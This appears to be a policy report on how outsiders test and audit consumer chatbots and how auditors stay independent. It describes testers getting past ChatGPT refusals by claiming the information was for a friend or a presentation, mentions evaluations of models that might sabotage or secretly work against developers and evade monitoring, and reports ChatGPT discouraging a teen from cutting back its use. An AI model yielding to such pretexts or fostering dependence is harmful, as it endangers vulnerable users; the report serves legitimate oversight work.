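total ≈ (company's faults × outsiders' faults) ÷ faults that both found

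Together the two teams found 50 faults, which leaves about 30 that neither found. The method assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, so the real number left would probably be higher.

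## What outside testers can establish about a chatbot

Outside testers can find faults that a developer missed, but what they can prove depends on their access. Anyone can send a chatbot prompts and read the answers. Test accounts show how it responds to a particular kind of user, while donated conversations and company logs show how it responds to real users. Testers need access to a company's records and staff to learn why it released a product in a given state.

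### Public prompts

With prompts alone, outside testers can prove that a chatbot can do something bad, since one bad answer is enough. They can also measure how often it gets a fixed set of questions wrong and use the results to compare products. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in 11 models this way.

One of the largest tests of this kind came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and a significant accuracy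 problem in 20%.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for its rivals, mostly because it cited sources badly. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini was slightly ahead by the EBU's counts, with serious errors in about 14% of its answers compared with 20% for ChatGPT. The ranking therefore depends on whether a reader cares more about accurate answers or about being able to check them.

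The test had some weaknesses. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The raters worked for organisations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their content, although project teams checked every significant problem the raters reported. The answers date from May and June 2025, and OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT before the results came out in October.

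The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the EBU (2025) study. The chatbots may well have improved, but the second study also included fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. The EBU calls for continuous independent monitoring because the products change so quickly.

### Accounts posing as teenagers

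Many protections for children work only inside the app, so testers have to open accounts as children. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about drugs. The researchers sent 20 prepared prompts and some follow-ups from each account. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they could easily get around the refusal by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

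They then sent the same 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, an interface that lets software query the model directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53%, to be harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The researchers wrote the prompts to probe for dangerous answers, so the 53% doesn't measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. The campaign group's own researchers classified the answers, though a second researcher checked the classifications.

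In the ChatGPT app, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer, compared with 36 through the API, even though each prompt was run 20 times through the API. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that hidden instructions in the app made ChatGPT more compliant, but the researchers' persistence in the longer app conversations could also explain the difference. Either way, testing only through the API would have made the app look safer than it was.

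In *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report that ChatGPT usually gave warnings, and often a crisis hotline, before giving the dangerous advice. The Associated Press, for which they wrote, reviewed more than three hours of the study's conversations with ChatGPT. They report that OpenAI didn't directly address the findings but said it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

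Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), covers 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots often gave appropriate answers to a single clear message, but did much worse in long conversations where symptoms emerged gradually, when they missed warning signs or drifted to side issues. The testers used teen accounts where these existed. Claude had none because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18.

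Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the most detailed of these tests. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a stricter mode for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had just finished testing ChatGPT on teen accounts, so it repeated the tests after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. These are the results for those 201 prompts:

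| What the answer did | Before teen mode | With teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT did worse in teen mode on some of these measures and better on one. The test used only 201 prompts, so the three-point fall in the third row could easily be chance, but the ten-point falls are less likely to be. The changes also varied widely by topic. Hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm fell from 88% to 77%, but those for substance use rose from 4% to 58%. Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound.

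Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not have caused all the differences. It also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, partly because ChatGPT still talked like a friend. When a tester said that other friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who wasn't involved, told NPR that such humanlike language is bad for children and probably for adults too, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

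The main dispute is about alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two accounts that had been through weeks of crisis testing produced two alerts each. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

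OpenAI replied that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work, which it added to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the assessment. According to the Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI argues that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media, which receives some of its funding from OpenAI, found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and stood by its conclusion.

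OpenAI's objection is reasonable for the accounts that had been linked for less than three hours, and four alerts are too few to support a theory about how the system works. But the test did establish that a parent who linked an account that afternoon would have had no protection and no way of knowing it.

Testers also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to check whether OpenAI's system would detect a child using an adult ChatGPT account. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing things like middle school homework and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age in its answers, but the system never moved the accounts into teen mode. The test doesn't show how often the system misses real children, whose habits may give it more evidence of their age.

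Other tests found similar gaps. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports delayed enforcement and risky content on a simulated teen account. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* summarises a July 2026 assessment in which Common Sense Media found that Google's AI search features repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, though apps with licensed human professionals did better.

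### How many clean tests are enough

These tests found failures easily, so they didn't need huge samples. It takes far more testing to show that a serious failure is rare.

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

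(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. Even that rate would mean 12,000 failures a week if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week.

Testers need far fewer conversations if they concentrate on the people at risk. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would now be about 1.8 million people. If all 12,000 failures happened in their conversations, the rate among them would be one in 150, and about 450 test conversations without a failure would be enough to rule out a rate that high. But the test conversations would have to resemble the ones these users actually have, and outsiders don't know what those look like.

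Long conversations make each trial slow. In Common Sense Media's testing, 150 messages took roughly an hour and a half, so 450 conversations of that length would take one person about 675 hours. A program can simulate the user much faster, but it may not ramble, change the subject or go quiet the way a depressed 15-year-old does.

Memory makes a chatbot harder to test because trials on the same account are no longer independent. If a chatbot remembers Monday's conversation, its behaviour on Tuesday partly depends on that conversation. A tester would need 450 separate accounts, each with a plausible history, to get 450 independent trials. Testing the effects of three months of use also takes time, unless the company lets testers load an artificial history.

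If outside testers can run 10,000 conversations a week, a test of 300,000 takes more than half a year. By then the company has probably changed the product, even if the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift". A clean result applies only to the version that the testers used.

Outsiders may not know which version they are testing. During a simulated psychotic crisis, ChatGPT asked one of Common Sense Media's testers to choose between two answers, explaining that the tester was giving feedback on a new version. Companies could help by giving each configuration a public version number and announcing changes to its safeguards. Testers could then rerun a smaller set of conversations after each change. This would catch a large decline in safety, though it wouldn't prove that serious failures are rare.

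### Real conversations and the privacy problem

Donated chat histories let researchers study real users without the company's cooperation, though Belli considers them a slow and difficult basis for an audit. The histories can show how a delusion develops over months or which excuses teenagers use to get around a chatbot's refusal, and researchers can use them to write more realistic tests.

Donated transcripts can't show how common a problem is, because someone whose family has just discovered a crisis may be keen to donate, while someone who is ashamed of what they told a chatbot probably isn't. They also don't show what happened inside the company, such as whether a filter flagged the conversation and nobody acted.

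Company logs would fill most of that gap. An auditor could draw a random sample of conversations in which users seemed suicidal and have clinicians judge the answers. The auditor would also have to sample conversations that the company's detector didn't flag, or the result would leave out everyone the detector missed. Logs still don't show what became of the users. Someone who stops writing after a bad conversation may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

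The obvious objection is privacy. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and removing names often isn't enough to hide who they are. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one of them from her searches. A long conversation about someone's school, illness and parents would probably be easier to trace. It would also contain information about other people, who never agreed to share it.

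Wrigley and Hanson of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, see a similar conflict inside companies. Detecting suicide risk means processing sensitive guesses about users' health, but privacy laws increasingly require companies to get consent and collect no more data than they need. They suggest clearer standards and safe harbours, rules that protect a company from penalties if it follows them.

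Auditors can avoid handling most of the data. They could send the company a program that runs on its logs and returns only totals, such as the share of conversations about suicide in which the chatbot mentioned a hotline. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using secure hardware that keeps each side's material hidden from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials have so far covered only small systems that weren't in live use.

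Some conversations need a human reader, because software can misjudge sarcasm or a vague goodbye. A few clinicians could read a sample on the company's premises, on monitored computers, after software had removed names and other identifying details. Businesses use similar "clean teams" to examine a rival's confidential records before a merger. Users should be able to opt out, although many refusals would make the sample less representative.

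Privacy justifies strict conditions on outsiders' access to chat logs, but not a complete ban. OpenAI's employees already read some teenagers' conversations. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes the company's head of youth and families as saying that full-time staff review all flagged content before OpenAI alerts a parent. A small outside team bound by confidentiality would add some risk, but it would be extending an existing practice.

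An auditor also needs to know that the company hasn't removed embarrassing conversations from the logs. The auditor could check this with little effort by holding a few hundred conversations from ordinary accounts and then looking for them in the logs. Since the auditor wrote them, this wouldn't expose any user's private conversations.

### No agreed measure of a missed crisis

Even with perfect access, testers would have to decide what counts as a failure. Some state laws require companion chatbots to detect suicidal users by "evidence-based methods". Wrigley and Hanson found that no widely accepted or consistently accurate method exists outside clinical settings. Today's chatbots often recognise explicit statements about suicide but miss indirect ones, such as "everyone would be better off without me".

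A good measure of crisis detection has to include both sensitivity, the share of real crises that the chatbot detects, and specificity, the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. A chatbot that gave everybody a hotline number would have perfect sensitivity but no specificity, and users would soon learn to ignore the number. ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that Common Sense Media's experts thought didn't need one.

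Experts also disagree about what a good answer looks like, as OpenAI's own clinicians often did. One might want a hotline number in every answer, while another might prefer the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe right now. Teen mode did both less often. Before the launch, nearly every answer to prompts that called for a crisis resource contained a question, and afterwards only 13% did.

A common test set would help. Clinicians from several institutions could label a few thousand realistic conversations, publish how often they agreed, and keep most of the set secret so that companies couldn't train on it. When the clinicians split evenly, it is probably fairest not to count the chatbot's answer as a pass or a fail.

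### Model internals, records and staff

Testers with more than black-box access can look inside the model. Gray-box access gives them a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights and the calculations behind an answer. Testers with either kind of access can often switch off filters or retrain the model to see what it can do.

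White-box access, which includes access to the model's weights, is very useful for finding abilities that ordinary tests miss, such as skill at hacking. For a consumer chatbot, it can show whether the model itself handles suicidal users well or depends on a filter that might fail. But the weights don't show how many teenagers use the product at three in the morning, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Logs and company records are probably more useful than white-box access for protecting users.

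Records and interviews can show what the company knew and what it did about it. Before OpenAI admitted that some testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, an outsider would have needed meeting notes or a candid employee to find out. Records can also be incomplete, because staff can leave things out and a company can choose which files to hand over.

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The cost estimates are rough.

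| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a system through the API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of logs from training and testing, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
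| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor checks it, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to cheat, and might suit a treaty between the United States and China.

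In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that only a few assessments had reached AAL-1 and that none had gone higher. One of those few was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their tests were one-off and focused on the model, with little attention to the rest of the product or the company's safety culture. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could go further if they get the promised access.

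Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible.

AAL-2 seems about right for the large consumer chatbots. An audit at that level can detect negligence and cherry-picked results, which seem more common than elaborate schemes to deceive auditors. An AAL-1 audit could easily miss things that matter to users, such as parental alerts, which an auditor working through the API never sees. Auditors at any level would therefore also need ordinary accounts in the app.

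### Which access would settle which dispute

Common Sense Media and OpenAI could settle much of their argument about alerts without special access. Testers could link 50 new accounts, wait a day and repeat the same conversations. If alerts still didn't arrive, OpenAI's records would show whether the software missed the messages or an employee decided not to alert the parents.

Outside testers need OpenAI's conversation logs to find out how much its October 2025 update helped people in distress, because the only figures so far come from the company. Clinicians from outside the company could rate random samples of conversations from before and after the update, without knowing which were which.

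The families suing OpenAI allege that it rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in May 2024. Outside testers could not confirm or refute this by prompting the model today. They would need the test schedule, the results and testimony from people who worked on the launch, which would require AAL-2 access or a court order.

None of these kinds of access would show whether chatbots make people lonelier, since lonely people may use them more. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot or different amounts of use, then follow up with them outside the app.

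### Legal protection for testers

Outside testers often have to break a company's rules. Posing as a 13-year-old or trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards usually violates its terms of service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports that OpenAI took no action against its test accounts, but the company could have closed them, as Facebook did with the New York University researchers' accounts.

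Companies can also sue researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had gathered data for research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. Even a lawsuit that fails can be expensive enough to deter a small group or a graduate student.

Outside testers now face somewhat less risk of prosecution in the United States. In 2020 a federal judge held that researchers who open fake accounts to test websites for discrimination don't violate the main anti-hacking law just by breaking the terms of service. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy covers testing for security flaws, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager counts as one.

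Some tests are illegal even when the tester's motives are good. After Grok produced sexualised images that appeared to show children, an outside group couldn't lawfully check the fix by trying to make more. The British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such images.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These safe harbours would protect only people who follow established good practice, and victims would still have someone to hold responsible. For chatbots, a law could stop companies from suing or banning testers who use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Testers might have to register their accounts with a regulator instead of the company, because a company that knew which accounts were theirs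 could give them special treatment.

The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. If a company decides, it could exclude its harshest critics, but a rule that covers anyone who claims to be a researcher would also protect people who collect jailbreaks to sell. A regulator or an independent panel could decide disputed cases, as ethics boards already do for research on human subjects.

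## Whether auditors can be independent of the firms they audit

An auditor with full access to a chatbot company's records may still write a misleading report if it fears losing the client. In most industries, the company chooses and pays its auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year.

A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $600,000 on average. Leniency stops paying only when:

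penalty for a false report > (rise in chance of losing the client × future profit) ÷ chance of getting caught

If somebody rechecks one report in five, the penalty in this example has to exceed $3 million. Many auditors will be honest even if the penalty is smaller, because they care about their reputation or the teenagers using the product. But the company can choose its auditor, and it has a reason to avoid the strictest.

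### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl bases his case against licensed private verifiers on the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

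The agencies had government certification, as AI verifiers would. Scholl argues that this didn't help because any penalty was years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival, whereas an agency that turned down business lost market share immediately. He also mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. In the example above, a fine of that size wouldn't deter a lenient auditor.

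Research on ratings mostly supports him. In 1974 Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issued bonds, as Moody's already did, instead of the investors who bought them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds before the switch, then rose until the gap disappeared. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the two agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, won market share. This weakens the case that competition would make AI verifiers better.

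Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whose proposal Scholl criticises, agrees with much of Scholl's account of the problem. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes licensing them and letting government revoke the licences. Scholl's example of the rating agencies shows that a licence alone isn't enough, but American regulators had little power to inspect those agencies until 2007. A government that regularly rechecked evaluators' work would have a better chance of preventing rubber-stamping.

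Financial auditing is a more encouraging precedent. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of the company's board. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. In 2023 the public board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors focus on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, auditors paid by the companies they audit seem to need permanent oversight.

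### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the regulator. The state already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

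They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the experiment changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineers from independent institutions repeated about a fifth of the measurements, usually within weeks.
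- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors made up readings that complied with it.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that hadn't hired them. Because these were the same people, incentives explain much of the difference.

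The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which presumably expected the regulator to act on reports it could now believe.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is very strong evidence for paying auditors differently, but it changed too many things at once to show how much each contributed. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, while a chatbot auditor may report to nobody with such powers. A second engineer can also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the share of suicidal users it refers to help, which a second team can also measure.

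### Audits of online platforms and hiring tools

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but with more safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must be audited every year by an independent auditor they choose and pay. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years.

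The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Auditors recorded breaches at several platforms, but the Act leaves many of its terms vague, so they often relied on benchmarks the platforms had set. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The Commission kept investigating platforms itself, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over matters including its verification badges and researchers' access to data. Nobody seems to have repeated a random sample of the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so it is hard to say whether auditors softened their findings because the platforms paid them.

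Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. They must publish a summary comparing how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so the other 373 could have been exempt or breaking the law. An employer with a bad audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and concluded that the law hadn't clearly defined an independent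 auditor, which left the industry to decide who qualified.

Enforcement was also weak, and an independence rule achieves little if a company can avoid the audit altogether. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

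### Who the AI evaluators are

AI evaluation is a young field, and the organizations in it are funded in very different ways. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though the companies give it significant free access to their models. Its funding has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, less than a fifth of the commitments it raised in six months of 2026.

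Some people doubt METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Such ties are hard to avoid because so few people can do this work. METR's founder, Barnes, writes that it has to compete with the developers for staff, and an evaluator might hesitate to offend a company they could later work for.

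Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. In January 2026 it left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) says it expects AI safety to be a large market and has raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents. Developers that it evaluates could become customers for those tools. To limit commercial pressure, the company is reserving some board seats for directors independent of its funders. It also removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

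Transluce, another small evaluator, is a non-profit, and Vals AI is a startup that raised $40 million in August 2026. Accenture is a far larger consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

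Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore risks losing more than its evaluation fee if it writes a damaging report. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so other evaluators could partly make up for this weakness. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several at once.

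### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, AI researchers and evaluators published a letter on what independence requires. More than 200 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to AFP, the letter says that, at a minimum, evaluators shouldn't belong to frontier companies, have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

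Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control and want several groups to get the same access as the developer's own safety staff. In the letter, they ask for protection from retaliation too.

These conditions would remove the worst conflicts, but a ban on payment tied to results doesn't solve the problem Scholl describes, because an assessor with a fixed fee can still worry about getting the next contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes the payment contingent on results, but a rating agency could have said much the same.

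### Access without payment

METR took no money for its August 2026 review of the Hugging Face incident, but it depended on OpenAI for access to transcripts. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at the company. They spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

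OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The two non-profits also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that when they made some decisions about drafting and redaction, they were influenced by the fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

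That admission is valuable because evaluators rarely make it publicly. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears much the same from evaluators, who want companies to let them back in. Evaluators paid from another source would still depend on the company for access unless they also had a right to return that it couldn't withdraw.

### Who controls the report

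In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

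Anthropic disputes that description of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones, including Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. The right to approve reports could be a sensible precaution during a trial period, but it could also let the company block a report.

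OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of assessors' publications, only the removal of confidential information. But its standard contract looked stricter in November 2025. The contract required assessors to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval, and its definition of confidential information included what they learned by testing unreleased models.

Companies have secrets worth protecting, and an audit report shouldn't teach people how to misuse a model. But the same detail may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. An investor writing in Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert decide what to withhold, and that the public version include the auditor's conclusion and the reason for each redaction. This seems better than leaving the decision to the company or the auditor. It would work particularly well for consumer chatbots,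 because an auditor can usually publish how often a product failed to recognize a crisis without revealing how the company trained it.

### OpenAI's four contracts

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Most of the details in the table come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
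|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
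| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo got fairly good publication terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

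The assessors have much less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. thezvi notes that they can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Goodfire's project is closer to contract work than to an audit. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites.

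Like the White House Accord, the assessments largely pass over ordinary users of ChatGPT, since they mainly concern models in training and inside OpenAI.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's review, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

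In his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

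OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It also says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and won't discuss individual cases in public.

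Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A company can have good legal reasons to keep such evidence private, and employees can break confidentiality rules for reasons they think are good. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff need to know what they can tell an evaluator. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three researchers asked the company to set clear rules on this. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. A written list of permitted subjects would help, but a law protecting employees who answer an auditor's questions truthfully would help more, since the company couldn't later change it.

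### Which remedy fixes which failure

People often propose a single remedy for conflicts of interest, but an auditor can lose its independence in several ways.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | Fear of losing the fee | The company may still choose the auditor or restrict its access |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Careless work |
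| Back-checks | False or careless findings | The cost of a second team with similar access |
| Rotation | An auditor growing too close to a client | The next auditor may also want repeat business |
| Publication rights | Buried findings | Auditors may soften a report to get invited back |
| Several evaluators at once | Reliance on one lenient or mistaken auditor | All of them may depend on the same company |

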